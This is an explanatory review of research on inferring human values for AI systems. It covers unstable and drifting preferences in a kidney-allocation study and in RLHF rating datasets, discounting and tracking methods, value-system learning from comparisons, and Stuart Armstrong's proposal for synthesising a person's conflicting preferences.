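| Person | Two answers from the same session differ | An early and a late answer differ |
|---|---|---|
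| Changes once, halfway through | 18% | 82% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% |

Response stability combines all the answers, so it hides this contrast. Even the sharper test would show only how long a change lasts. For example, someone who is tired for a whole session may consistently give answers that they would reject the next morning.

### Four groups of participants

Keswani and colleagues split the participants into four groups at the median of each measure. Because "unstable" here means less stable than the median participant, the group sizes do not show how common instability is.

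| Repeated answers | Weights across sessions | People | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| More stable | More stable | 147 | They relied more and more on their most important feature |
| More stable | Less stable | 49 | They did the same, but started with more features |
| Less stable | More stable | 55 | They kept using many features, with little change |
| Less stable | Less stable | 153 | They kept using many features and changed the weights a lot |

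To measure how many features a person used, the researchers calculated the entropy of the features' importance. It is 2.08 if all eight features count equally, 0.69 if only two count and do so equally, and 0 if only one counts. Entropy fell over time in both groups with more stable answers. The group whose answers and weights were both unstable decided faster than the group with unstable answers but stable weights, which may mean that its members deliberated less and chose more randomly.

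These differences affect how well an AI can predict people's choices. Small neural networks, each trained on one person's choices using the Bradley-Terry model, had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. A version of the language model GPT-2 trained on everyone's answers together had a gap of only 5 points, but it did worse than the personal networks for every group.

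Predictions also got worse with time. The researchers trained the personal models on one session and tested them on later ones. For people who were unstable on both measures, the error rate clearly rose with the number of questions since training in three of the four cases. The rise was small. For models trained on the first session, the fitted error rate rises from about 27% after ten questions to about 31% after 240, assuming the regression uses natural logarithms.

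A change of values would explain this, but so would growing carelessness, which makes later answers harder to predict. Training a model on the fourth session and testing it on earlier ones would help to separate the two explanations. The model should predict the first session less well than the third if values have changed, but at least as well if later answers are only noisier.

### Which judgement should an AI follow?

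Suppose a participant begins by weighing all eight features and ends by looking only at the years of life gained. If a hospital trained an AI on the last session, the AI would ignore dependent children and time on the waiting list. Keswani and colleagues offer two explanations for this kind of change, and both predict the same choices. The participant may have been tired and taken a short cut, in which case the earlier answers are a better guide. Or the participant may have worked out what matters through practice, since people often form preferences while they choose, in which case the later answers are better.

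People who keep changing their answers are just as hard to interpret. Their views may still be forming, in which case the AI should wait and ask more questions. They may instead have a settled habit of weighing each case in detail, and Keswani and colleagues suggest that the AI could then follow their present preferences and point out the inconsistencies to them. The researchers conclude that whether an AI should follow the earlier preference, the later one, an average or something else depends on why the person changed. If someone gave priority to parents and then decided that this was unfair to childless patients, an average would give parents half the priority, which the person never thought right.

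Sometimes a person may have no judgement to follow. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for repeated ratings in PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot answers. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. The researchers examined 44 cases in which someone's scores for identical content differed by at least 15 points. They classed 25 as "non-attitudes", answers from people with no real opinion, and 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. These labels depend on the researchers' view of which content could support an opinion, so they also rest on normative assumptions.

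Discarding the inconsistent people is not neutral either. In PluriHarms, a collection of ratings of how harmful requests to an AI are, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing the highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. A company that removes these raters as noise therefore ends up with a stricter chatbot, though the ratings don't show that the stricter judgements are right.

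### What reasons and reflection could add

To tell a considered change of judgement from an accidental one, an observer needs evidence of how the person reached each answer or what they think of it afterwards.

One source of evidence is the reasons people give. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 people about similar choices. Four changed their opinions during the discussion, and six expressed uncertainty about their judgements, some of whom said that more information about the patients might change their decision. Half used thresholds or other rules that a simple weighted sum cannot express. An observer who saw only the final choices could easily mistake such a rule for a series of errors.

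The reasons people give are not fully reliable evidence, though. In the larger study, people who completed all five sessions also rated how much each feature had influenced them. The ratings differed most from the fitted weights among the people with the most stable answers, who seemed to use few features but reported using more. They may have misjudged what influenced them, or described how they thought people should decide. The difference between the groups was of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.05).

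A researcher could also use reflection as evidence by showing a participant both of her answers, asking which she stands by, and asking again a month later. If she keeps the later answer and her reason also fits her other choices, the change was probably considered. If she cannot say why the answers differ and picks one arbitrarily, the difference was probably noise. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong note that people sometimes change a moral belief after hearing a good counter-argument, or after noticing that it conflicts with a principle they hold, and that philosophers would welcome such changes. A designer who follows the reflective answer must still assume that reflection improves moral judgement, which many people would accept but which choices cannot establish.

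Response times are easier to collect. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses a standard psychological model in which evidence for each option builds up until it reaches a threshold, so people decide faster when they have a stronger preference. The paper proves that a system given only choices cannot adapt to every new kind of person, and that adding response times removes this obstacle. An observer could also use response times to interpret reversals. If both answers were slow, the reversal suggests that the person found the options almost equally good. If both were quick and confident, a real change is more likely, unless the person had stopped reading the questions.

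### Following a change with a short memory

Several methods track changes in a person's values without trying to explain them. *Inferring Non-Stationary Human Preferences for Human-Agent Teams* (Hughes, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) describes one for a robot that works with a person. The robot applies IRL to short windows of the person's recent behaviour and uses each result to update its beliefs about the weights in the person's reward function. If those beliefs change sharply between updates, the robot infers that the person's goals have changed. In a simulation, the method tracked changing rewards and improved teamwork.

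The length of the window, meaning the number of recent answers an observer counts, matters a great deal. Suppose a person prefers patient A to patient B and chooses A 80% of the time, about as consistently as people answered the hardest comparisons in the kidney study. The observer assumes the person prefers whichever patient they chose most often in their last few answers. Later the person comes to prefer B and chooses B 80% of the time.

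| Answers in the window | Chance of a wrong majority when nothing has changed | New answers before the majority should turn after a real change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1 |
| 5 | 6% | 3 |
| 15 | 0.4% | 8 |

If a question is shown twice per session, collecting eight new answers would take four sessions. Using only the latest answer would reflect a change immediately, but a single answer is wrong one time in five.

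The best length depends on how fast the person is changing. If the chance of choosing A drifts by δ per answer, the average of the last w answers has an expected squared error of roughly

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{w} + \left(\frac{\delta w}{2}\right)^2$$

where p is the chance of choosing A. The first part comes from noise and shrinks with a longer window. The second comes from out-of-date answers and grows. With p near 0.8, the best window is about 15 answers if the drift is one percentage point per answer, and about 68 if it is a tenth of that. So to choose a window well, the observer must already know roughly how much of the variation is real change, which is the very thing that choices leave unclear.

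A constant step size has a similar effect without a sharp cut-off. After each answer x, which is 1 for patient A and 0 for B, the observer moves the estimate m part of the way towards it:

$$m \leftarrow m + \mu (x - m)$$

An ordinary average uses a step μ that shrinks as answers accumulate. After 100 answers, a new one moves the average by only about 1%, so if the person then changes, the estimate takes another 100 answers to get halfway to the new level. With a constant step of 0.1, it takes seven answers, but the estimate never settles. In the example above, it keeps varying by about 9 percentage points around the true value. A step of 0.02 reduces this to about 4 points, but the estimate then needs about 35 answers to get halfway.

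*Langevin Dynamics for Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms* (Krishnamurthy and Yin, 2021) applies this idea to IRL. An observer watches learning agents that move step by step in whatever direction seems to increase their reward. It bases its own moves on theirs, giving more weight to agents near its current position, and adds some randomness. In the long run, it visits each point with probability proportional to the exponential of a multiple of the reward there, so the reward function can be estimated from how often it visits each point. Its constant step size lets it keep adapting when the reward function jumps.

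Krishnamurthy and Yin analyse three cases, in which rewards change more slowly than the observer learns, at the same rate, or faster. If the rewards change much faster, the observer can at best recover a blend of them. The method also requires access to the agents' successive estimates, which are available for some machines but not for a person deciding about kidneys. The motivating example in Krishnamurthy (2025), *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, is an adversary's radar.

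### Discounting older comparisons

Companies usually train chatbots on comparisons from many people, collected over months or years. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is an alternative to standard RLHF that trains the chatbot on these comparisons without a separate reward model. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, adapt it to preference drift by giving older comparisons less weight. If someone preferred answer a to answer a′ at time t, and the present is time T, the method chooses the rewards r that minimise

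$$-\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1} \log \sigma\big(r(a_i) - r(a'_i)\big)$$

σ turns a difference in reward into a Bradley-Terry probability, and γ now discounts the past instead of the future. With γ = 0.95, a comparison about 14 steps old counts half as much as a new one, and one 50 steps old counts 8% as much. At γ = 1, every comparison counts equally, as in ordinary DPO. The chatbot's own probabilities replace r, so training changes the chatbot directly.

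Son and colleagues split the error into a learning part, from having too little relevant data, and a tracking part, from using old data. Their theory recommends

$$\gamma = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{B}{dT}}$$

where B is an upper limit on the total drift, d is the number of weights to learn and T is the number of time steps. With 8 weights, 100 steps and a limit of 2, γ is 0.95, and if the limit is four times higher, γ is 0.9. The designer has to know B in advance, just as the observer with a window had to know the speed of change. Drift also makes data less valuable. With stationary preferences, the usual guarantee needs four times as much data to halve the possible loss, but Son and colleagues' guarantee needs sixteen times as much.

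They tested the method on simulated drift. In one experiment, they labelled a set of comparisons with one reward model up to a certain date and with another afterwards. When the switch came late and reversed most of the labels, the discounted version was up to 20 percentage points more accurate than ordinary DPO at predicting the new preferences. In another, opinions moved gradually from those of the United States to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil, and the discounted version was more than 60% accurate, compared with about 55% for ordinary DPO. Without drift, the two methods performed equally well. A sliding window did about as well as discounting in a small synthetic test, but took longer to train.

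The newest labels in these experiments are correct by design, so the results show that the method can follow a change but not that doing so is desirable. With real data, if a company replaces its raters halfway through, discounting older labels gives the new raters more influence, even if no individual has changed their mind. Keswani and colleagues conclude that discounting may suit legitimate changes and that methods built to resist noise may suit random ones, but a designer must know which kind of change has occurred before choosing.

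Sliding windows and discounting also forget everything at the same rate, although a person who starts to want longer answers probably still wants accurate ones. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) describes a system designed to forget only what is out of date. The system chooses between responses from different language models for each user, and records how much evidence it has about each combination of features. When its prediction of a user's score is unusually far off, it becomes less certain about only the features involved, and tries more alternatives. In tests on PRISM with simulated drift, it scored 3 to 10 points higher than sliding windows and discounting.

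PEARL cannot distinguish a changed preference from a careless score when a prediction turns out wrong. It lowers its confidence after about 40% of interactions, so ordinary variation in scores probably triggers this often. Such variation is common in PRISM, where Ghafouri and colleagues found that people's scores for near-identical exchanges differed by at least 15 points in 20% of the pairs they checked. False alarms do little harm when the system only tries another chatbot answer, since the next score can correct it, but they would do more harm if the system allocated kidneys.

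### What systems do now

According to Keswani and colleagues, most current systems do not track how a person's judgements change. Standard practice treats such changes as a fault in the data. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists "annotator drift" among the common sources of error in RLHF and recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates how reliable each rater is and gives more weight to comparisons on which raters agree. This weighting makes sense when raters are tired, but it would also reduce the influence of someone who had thought harder than the others and changed their mind.

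Many developers lack the data to use a method that accounts for drift. Discounting older comparisons requires the date of each one, and measuring noise requires the same person to judge the same item twice. Ghafouri and colleagues report that the more widely used RLHF datasets lack the necessary repeated items or time records.

Repeating even a small number of judgements can help show which kinds are unstable. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked ten people to judge 75 pairs of chatbot answers again after three days. They favoured the same answer in 74% of the pairs where they had first called it much better, but in only 59% of those where they had called it slightly better. The researchers therefore tested their reward model only on the strong preferences, which excluded many unstable judgements but also any close calls that people had thought about carefully.

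## Learning which values people hold and how they rank them

In the kidney study, some people gave a lot of weight to whether a patient had dependent children. They may have wanted to protect the children or to reward people who look after others, but we can't tell which from the fitted weights. Some researchers therefore use named values, such as safety, freedom or comfort, and estimate how much each matters to each person. An assistant could then tell a traveller that it thinks she ranks comfort above cost, and she could correct it. She would find it much harder to check a reward of 3.8 for one train and 3 for another.

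### Identifying, estimating and aggregating values

*Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues, 2023) divides value inference into three steps: identifying which values matter in a given context, estimating how each person ranks them, and aggregating these rankings for the group. Context matters because a person who usually puts freedom above safety may reverse the order during a pandemic.

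Ethicists and psychologists have drawn up lists of basic values meant to apply everywhere, but Liscio and colleagues consider these lists too general for practical decisions. They want a separate list for each context, which the people affected help write and researchers update over time. Existing methods fall short of this. For example, some of the same researchers earlier developed a method in which a small group of experts identifies values in what people have written.

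One proposal is to estimate people's values from their reasons as well as their actions. Questionnaires tend to produce hypothetical answers that do not match real behaviour, while actions often leave the values behind them unclear. For example, two people may both vote against a curfew, one because she cares most about freedom and the other because she thinks it won't work.

Aggregating people's values requires an ethical choice. Suppose three people give safety 20%, 20% and 80% of the total weight. A utilitarian method, which minimises the sum of the distances from everyone's weights, gives 20%. An egalitarian method, which minimises the largest distance, gives 50%. If the third person falsely reports 100%, the utilitarian result stays at 20% but the egalitarian one rises to 60%. Liscio and colleagues warn that a single false report can distort egalitarian aggregation in this way. They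 add that a single consensus may represent nobody, as with the 50% here, so a divided group may need several.

An imaginary citizen, Amber, illustrates how the steps interact. Her estimated ranking of values differs noticeably from her society's. The list of values may lack one she cares about, the system may have misread her behaviour, or the aggregation may need adjusting. An AI agent would ask her, for example, why she supported a particular proposal, and use her answer to decide which step to revisit. Because this is a research agenda and not an experiment, it is unclear how much such questions would improve the estimates. An agent that guides Amber's reflection might also change the values it is trying to learn.

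### Scoring outcomes and weighing the scores

Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a finished list of value labels and learn the rest. A value grounding function gives each outcome a score for how well it serves each value. A value system then weighs these scores for a particular agent. If $A_i(e)$ is the score of outcome e on value i, and $w_i$ is the weight the agent gives that value, the agent prefers the outcome with the highest total:

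$$A(e) = \sum_i w_i A_i(e)$$

In their example, a driver cares twice as much about efficiency as about sustainability:

| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Total with weights 2 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| Motorway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

The driver takes the motorway, although it is slower, because it saves so much fuel. But "twice as much" means little without the units. If we measured fuel in a unit twice as large, the sustainability scores would be −1.0 and −0.6. The same weights would then give totals of −4.6 and −4.8, and the driver would go through the city.

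For a journey of many steps, each value has its own reward function, and its scores are summed over the steps. The agent's overall reward is the weighted sum of these functions, so the result is an ordinary MDP in which each part of the reward corresponds to a named value. The model assumes that nobody wants less of a listed value and that anything else only breaks ties. If someone takes the motorway out of habit, the method will therefore attribute the choice to one of the listed values.

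### Learning the scores and the weights

An expert who always takes the safest of three routes does not show how the other two compare. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues therefore ask experts to compare two journeys on one value at a time and to rate the difference as a number between 0 and 1. The number follows the Bradley-Terry formula, but here it measures the size of the difference rather than the probability of a choice. An answer of 0.73 means that the first journey scores 1 point higher, and 0.88 means 2 points. The method needs these sizes because a value system involves trading one value against another. If we knew only that the city route is faster and the motorway greener, we couldn't predict which one the driver would take.

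A neural network learns scores that reproduce the experts' answers. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove that if a chain of comparisons connects all the journeys, the learned scores differ from the true ones only by a constant, which doesn't affect any choice. The proof covers only the journeys that the experts compared, and it assumes precise answers. Since few people could give such answers, the researchers suggest asking for ratings on a scale and converting them. That brings back the problem of units, because one person may rate a difference as two points and another may rate the same difference as four.

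To learn the weights, the method keeps the scores fixed and applies maximum entropy IRL to the agent's behaviour, so it only has to estimate two or three numbers for each agent.

### Simulated firefighters and drivers

One test simulated firefighters in a burning building who weigh professionalism (following good practice) against proximity (saving lives at all costs). After 10,000 comparisons for each value, the learned scores ranked more than 98% of test pairs correctly under every set of weights tried. The method then recovered the weights almost exactly, for example inferring 0.201 and 0.800 for a firefighter with weights of 0.2 and 0.8.

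The other test simulated drivers who care about sustainability, comfort and efficiency, using part of Shanghai's road network. The method reproduced their routes perfectly but did not always recover the weights they gave to these three values. One driver had weights of 0, 0.33 and 0.67, and the method inferred 0.148, 0.405 and 0.447. Fast roads in this network also save fuel, so moving some weight from efficiency to sustainability does not change the route.

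The error in the inferred weights could matter for other choices. Suppose a new road is just as comfortable as the old one and saves 1 unit of time but uses 4 more units of fuel. This driver would take it, since he does not care about fuel. An assistant using the inferred weights would keep him on the old road, because under those weights the new one gains 0.447 for time and loses 0.592 for fuel.

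The conditions of both tests favoured the method. The simulated agents chose by weighted sums, as the model assumes, and the algorithm had access to their exact policies. With real people, it would have only a sample of their behaviour.

### Groups with different priorities

Different people can give the same values different weights. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, assume that everyone in a society agrees on what each value means, and sort people into groups with different weights. They judge the result by three measures:

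- Coherence is how often the shared scores agree with people's own judgements about each value.
- Representativeness is how often a group's weights predict its members' choices.
- Conciseness is how often the two most similar groups would choose differently.

The algorithm assigns each person to the group whose weights best predict their choices, refits the scores and weights, and repeats. It prioritises coherence, so it does not distort a value's meaning to improve its predictions. Occasional random changes, such as removing a group, help it escape poor solutions.

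The researchers applied it to 388 Swiss train travellers, who each chose between two routes nine times. With three groups, it found:

| Travellers | Weight on time | Weight on cost | Weight on comfort | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 262 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 86.5% |
| 88 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 79.7% |
| 38 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.06 | 81.6% |

The three groups' value systems predicted 84.5% of choices overall, compared with 80.7% for a single value system, or about one more correct prediction for every three travellers. Some improvement was expected because each traveller joins whichever group fits best.

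The groups are related to the purpose of the trip, although the algorithm had no information about it. Business travellers made up 23% of the group that valued time, compared with 9% of all travellers. But the same woman may take the fast train when her employer pays and the cheap one when she pays for herself. The survey recorded only one purpose per traveller, so it cannot show whether the groups contain different kinds of people or similar people in different situations.

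The weight on comfort is also hard to interpret, because the researchers, not the travellers, defined comfort. They counted a route as more comfortable if it had fewer changes and more frequent trains. When a route was better in only one of these respects, as happened in 28% of cases, this definition did not constrain how the model scored comfort. With only one group, the model put 99% of the weight on comfort, and the researchers suspect that this lack of constraint was the reason.

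A later paper extends the method to decisions with many steps: Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*. The new algorithm also learns a policy for each group. As it learns, it asks people to compare examples of the behaviour that its current policies produce, since scores learned from a fixed set of examples may be wrong for behaviour that the examples do not cover. The researchers tested it on simulated firefighters and on a simulated car that balances reaching its destination against safety and comfort:

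| | Firefighters | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated people | 15 | 28 |
| Different value systems among them | 5 | 14 |
| Groups found | 4 or 5 | 4 to 6 |
| Preferences predicted by the earlier method | 91.5% | 77.1% |
| Preferences predicted by the new method | 96.8% | 90.8% |

The new method predicted preferences in the car test well with less than half the true number of value systems. It was less successful at learning what comfort meant. Its comfort scores disagreed with the simulated people's own judgements in a quarter of cases, so the weights it learned for "comfort" partly reflected something else.

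The extra questions make the method impractical for now. With the published settings, each simulated firefighter compares about 88,000 pairs of action sequences on average. At the pace of the kidney study, a person would need more than 500 hours to make that many comparisons. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues accept that real applications will have to use far fewer questions.

### When people mean different things by the same value

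Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, allow people to differ in what they take each value to mean, as well as in how much weight they give it. In their example, four friends choose between a private car and car sharing by rating each option from 1 to 7 for power, tradition and safety. One friend gives the private car 7 for all three values and car sharing 1, while another does the reverse. These two would disagree whatever their priorities, because every value favours the car for one and sharing for the other. A method that assumes shared meanings would wrongly attribute their opposite choices to different priorities.

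One method starts from people's existing value systems and looks for groups that can agree. Each person states how far the group's ratings and weights may differ from their own. The algorithm links people with similar views, then moves each person's position towards those of their neighbours while pulling it back towards the original. It drops a link when an agreement would exceed someone's limit. Changes carry a larger penalty on the values a person cares about more. Moving a safety rating by one point carries a penalty of 6.25 for someone who gives safety a weight of 0.6, but only about 2 for someone who gives it 0.3.

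In two case studies with real survey data, this produced agreements that suited individuals substantially better than those from existing methods. However, the studies measured success by closeness to each person's own value system, and several agreements will naturally be closer to people than one. Having several agreements also doesn't settle decisions that bind everyone. A government that can impose only one set of pandemic rules, for example, still has to choose between the groups.

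### Adding a value or following a change

These methods can learn each person's weights, the groups and the meanings of the values, but the list of labels stays fixed. Suppose a Swiss traveller becomes worried about infection and starts taking slower, emptier trains. If the list contains only time, cost and comfort, the algorithm would probably infer that she cares less about time.

To add health to the list, researchers would first have to record how crowded each train is, which the Swiss data did not include. They would then need to compare which routes are healthier and refit everyone's weights, since these must add up to 1. They would also need some sign that a value was missing. Worse predictions could be one, but a change in the weights would cause those too. Asking the traveller why she took the slow train would be more direct.

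Dropping a value is easier, because the algorithm can set its weight to zero. But people's choices may not show whether zero is the right weight. On the Shanghai roads, the algorithm could move much of the weight on sustainability to efficiency with little effect on the routes, even for drivers who care about fuel.

Tracking how one person's values change would require dated observations. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that fixed datasets cannot track evolving values. An observer could re-estimate the weights from recent behaviour, or model them as drifting over time, as Ashwood and colleagues do for mice. In the mouse studies, two desires trading places could look the same as one preference reversing, because the method learned the goal maps and their weights from the same behaviour. Named values would avoid this ambiguity because separate comparisons fix what each one means.

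The meanings can also change. A driver who comes to believe that motorways are dangerous will avoid them, which looks like a greater concern for safety. The observer could detect this by asking her again which route is safer. Even accurate weights would describe only her current priorities, which may differ from the ones she would like to have.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest learning separate weights for each context when values switch with the situation. A driver might favour efficiency in general but sustainability in densely populated areas. They leave this to future work, including whether an algorithm could find the contexts by itself.

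### Values that nobody has acted on

All these methods learn from choices or comparisons that people have made. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, argues that such choices cover only a small part of what people care about. For example, he doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never had to make a choice that shows it. He calls this the value generalisation problem, and argues that it becomes more serious as AI systems become able to affect more things. Statistics can predict whether someone will like a new band, but not how they would feel about something unprecedented.

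His solution is to infer values from other values. People want many things because of what they lead to, so an observer who knows someone's basic values and beliefs can work out the rest. He gives the value of an outcome o as

$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_i \text{Impact}(o, x_i)$$

Here r(o) is how much the person values o for its own sake. Impact(o, x) is how much o changes the expected value of a further outcome x, according to the person's beliefs. Suppose Miriam rates having flu at −100 and believes a vaccine would cut her risk from 10% to 4%. The vaccination is then worth 6 to her, even if she does not value it for its own sake. If she believed she was already immune, it would be worth nothing.

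De Font-Reaulx argues that IRL tends to leave out this structure and wrongly treat means as ends. An observer who assigns a reward to vaccination itself has no reason to conclude that Miriam wants to avoid flu. This criticism is fair for many applications but not for MDPs in general, because an MDP that included flu and its risks could represent her reason for getting vaccinated. De Font-Reaulx accepts that reinforcement learning has the tools for this.

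We can test his argument with a choice nobody has faced yet. Suppose a company invents a pill that prevents grief. A woman whose mother has just died rates months of grief at −10, and the pill would cut the chance of it from 90% to 10%. That reduction is worth 8 to her, so an observer who knows only that she dislikes pain will predict that she wants the pill. But she may think it would be wrong to feel nothing after her mother's death. If she rates that wrong at −20, the pill's total value to her is −12.

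The scorpion is an easier case because it matters only because of its effect on familiar things such as health. The same is true of the unprecedented catastrophes that de Font-Reaulx discusses, since they would destroy what people already care about. With the pill, the observer also has to know whether the woman values grieving for its own sake. Her other behaviour might help to show this. If she rereads her father's letters even though they make her cry, she probably values remembering him more than avoiding pain. The observer could conclude this only if it considered remembering the dead as a possible value, and a fixed list of labels might leave that value out.

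Different basic values can explain the same action. Miriam may have got vaccinated against flu to protect herself or to protect her grandmother. A new spray that stopped her from passing on flu, but not from catching it, would be valuable to her only if she wanted to protect her grandmother. De Font-Reaulx proposes a formula that uses prior information about her to decide between these explanations, but he does not test it on people.

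He also leaves open what an AI should do when a value depends on a false belief. If a smoker underestimates the harm of smoking, the formula gives one value for smoking under the smoker's beliefs and another under accurate ones, but it does not determine which an assistant should act on.

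## Building one set of values from a person's conflicting preferences

A smoker may want a cigarette, want to stay healthy, and want to be someone who keeps his resolutions. Stuart Armstrong, who proved with Mindermann that behaviour alone does not determine a person's values, doubts that such a person has a single true set of values. He proposes building one from the person's conflicting preferences and accepting it if it is good enough. He explains the plan in the Future of Life Institute interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019).

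Nobody has a satisfactory definition of a person's true reward function, so *Learning values, or defining them?* argues that designers should ask whether a learning procedure is itself a good definition of human values. People who believe in a true function tend instead to treat each flaw in a procedure as a failure to reach it. *Value learning in the absence of ground truth* gives an everyday reason to doubt that one fixed set of values exists. People usually think it is fine to leave a party early, but not when the party is for their sister's wedding, and no rule written in advance covers every such exception.

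### Comparisons inside a person's head

Armstrong starts from partial preferences, which are comparisons a person makes in her head between two situations that differ in one respect. For example, a woman planning a trip to the cinema imagines going with a friend and going alone, and judges going with the friend to be better. Her mental picture leaves out almost everything else in the universe, so it gives no general rule for what she would want in other situations. Each partial preference has a weight, which is how strongly she feels about it.

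Armstrong acknowledges that treating these comparisons as her preferences is a normative assumption. This assumption avoids the No Free Lunch theorem because it draws on what happens inside the brain as well as on behaviour. It also explains why other evidence can mislead. When people lie about what they want, their words differ from their mental comparison. An AI that knows this can recognise new kinds of lie instead of relying on a list of old ones.

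An AI would first have to work out what a pattern of brain activity refers to. Armstrong suggests testing its interpretation by prediction. If a pattern stands for hunger, for example, it should predict that the person will soon eat. The AI would also have to predict how she would answer questions she has never considered. Armstrong would allow only short questions that leave her in a normal state of mind, because a long conversation could create the preference the questioner was looking for.

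The wording of even a short question can give a person a new preference. Armstrong's *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* gives the example of a person who has no opinion about liposuction. She will come to oppose it if the question's description of it begins "lazy people can cheat by", but not if it begins "efficient people can optimise by".

The AI would handle false beliefs separately. Someone may want to be slim only because she expects to be healthier and happier. The AI would predict how she would react to becoming slim without those benefits, and to getting the benefits without becoming slim. If only the benefits matter to her, the AI would shift the importance she gave slimness to health and happiness. For a smoker who underestimates the harm, the AI would keep both his wish for pleasure and his wish for health, but weigh them using the true risks.

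### Adding up the preferences

The AI then groups similar preferences and extends them to new cases. A taste for seeing films with friends might extend to watching them together in virtual reality, if the friend seemed present enough. Finally, the AI puts the preferences on a common scale, multiplies each by its weight and adds them up. In Armstrong's first version, each value v has a weight w(v) and an endorsement e_v(R), which measures how far someone who holds v approves of pursuing the reward R. The combined reward is

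$$R_{\text{total}} = \sum_R \max\Big(0,\ \sum_v w(v)\,e_v(R)\Big)\,R$$

The floor of zero keeps disapproval of a preference from turning into a preference for the opposite. For example, "I'm not worried about my weight" can cancel someone's reason to stay slim, but it doesn't give her a reason to get fat.

Armstrong expects the weighted sum to produce compromises, because people's preferences are rarely exact opposites. Suppose the office worker's preference for burgers has a weight of 0.4 and the preference for health has a weight of 0.45. A burger scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, and a salad scores the reverse, so the salad wins by 0.45 to 0.4. If the canteen adds a chicken wrap that scores 0.7 on both, its total is 0.7 × 0.85, or about 0.6, and it beats both dishes. A wrap that scored only 0.5 on both would lose to the salad, so a compromise wins only when it satisfies both preferences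 fairly well.

The common scale is harder to justify. Armstrong uses "mean-max" normalisation, which gives the best possible outcome a score of 1 and the average outcome a score of 0. He says he has found no method with all the formal properties one would want. To see the difficulty, take the same weights and suppose that salad rates 10 for health and burgers rate 4, while for pleasure the ratings are the other way round. Now add fried cheese, which rates 1 for health and 7 for pleasure:

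| Menu | Total for salad | Total for burger | Total for fried cheese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad and burger | 0.05 | −0.05 | |
| Salad, burger and fried cheese | 0.05 | 0.31 | −0.36 |

Adding the cheese makes the burger rank first, even though the cheese itself ranks last and her feelings about salads and burgers have not changed. The cheese lowers the average healthiness of the options, so the burger looks less unhealthy by comparison.

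Some preferences are about the kind of person one wants to be. Armstrong thinks these are more fragile, and combines them using something close to a minimum, so that none is neglected too much. Suppose a person could be perfectly honest (1) but hardly kind (0.2), or moderately good at both (0.55 each). The honest version has the higher sum, at 1.2 against 1.1, but the balanced version has the higher minimum, at 0.55 against 0.2.

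### A wish about which preference should win

People also have preferences about their preferences, which Armstrong calls meta-preferences. Suppose that, before any meta-preference applies, the office worker gives burgers a weight of 0.6 and health a weight of 0.45. She also wishes her cravings counted for less, and this wish has a weight of 0.4. If the wish counts fully against the craving, it lowers the weight on burgers to 0.2, which is less than the weight on health.

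With several values that bear on one another, the result can depend on which one the AI applies first. Armstrong's first version puts them in some order σ and calculates

$$w_\sigma(v) = \max\Big(0,\ w(v) + \sum_{u \text{ before } v} w_\sigma(u)\,e_u(v)\Big)$$

Only values earlier in the order can change the weight of v. The AI repeats the calculation for every possible order and averages the results:

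| Order | Weight on burgers | Weight on health | Lunch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wish first, then burgers | 0.2 | 0.45 | Salad |
| Burgers first, then wish | 0.6 | 0.45 | Burger |
| Average of both orders | 0.4 | 0.45 | Salad |

Now suppose she also dislikes being strict with herself. This attitude has a weight of 0.5 and counts fully against the wish, so if the AI applies it first, it reduces the wish to zero. The wish therefore lowers the weight on burgers in only two of the six possible orders, and the average weight is 0.47, so she gets the burger.

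According to *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9*, Armstrong's later version sorts preferences by level and works from the top down. For the simple wish, this always gives burgers a weight of 0.2, whereas averaging gives 0.4. If health had a weight of 0.3, the later version would choose salad and the earlier one would choose a burger. Working from the top down seems closer to what someone means when she wishes her cravings counted for less, but it doesn't work when two wishes refer to each other.

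Armstrong worked through the later procedure in *Full toy model for preference learning*. An imaginary robot sorts red cubes and blue eggs from a conveyor belt into bins, and dislikes seeing objects move along the belt. It has never compared an egg on the belt with an egg anywhere else, so the procedure gives positions on and off the belt the same average score. Oddly, this makes some positions on the belt count as good. The robot also has a meta-preference that only the bins should matter, which happens to remove these odd scores, but they would remain for a robot without that meta-preference.

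### Good enough by one's own lights

Armstrong calls a result adequate if it doesn't lead to outcomes that are disastrous by the person's current values. Any value she holds strongly must also have a strong influence on the result, unless her other values conflict strongly with it. He prefers this standard to elegance because elegant theories tend to leave out much of what people care about. For example, a theory that counts only pleasure is complete and simple but omits most human values.

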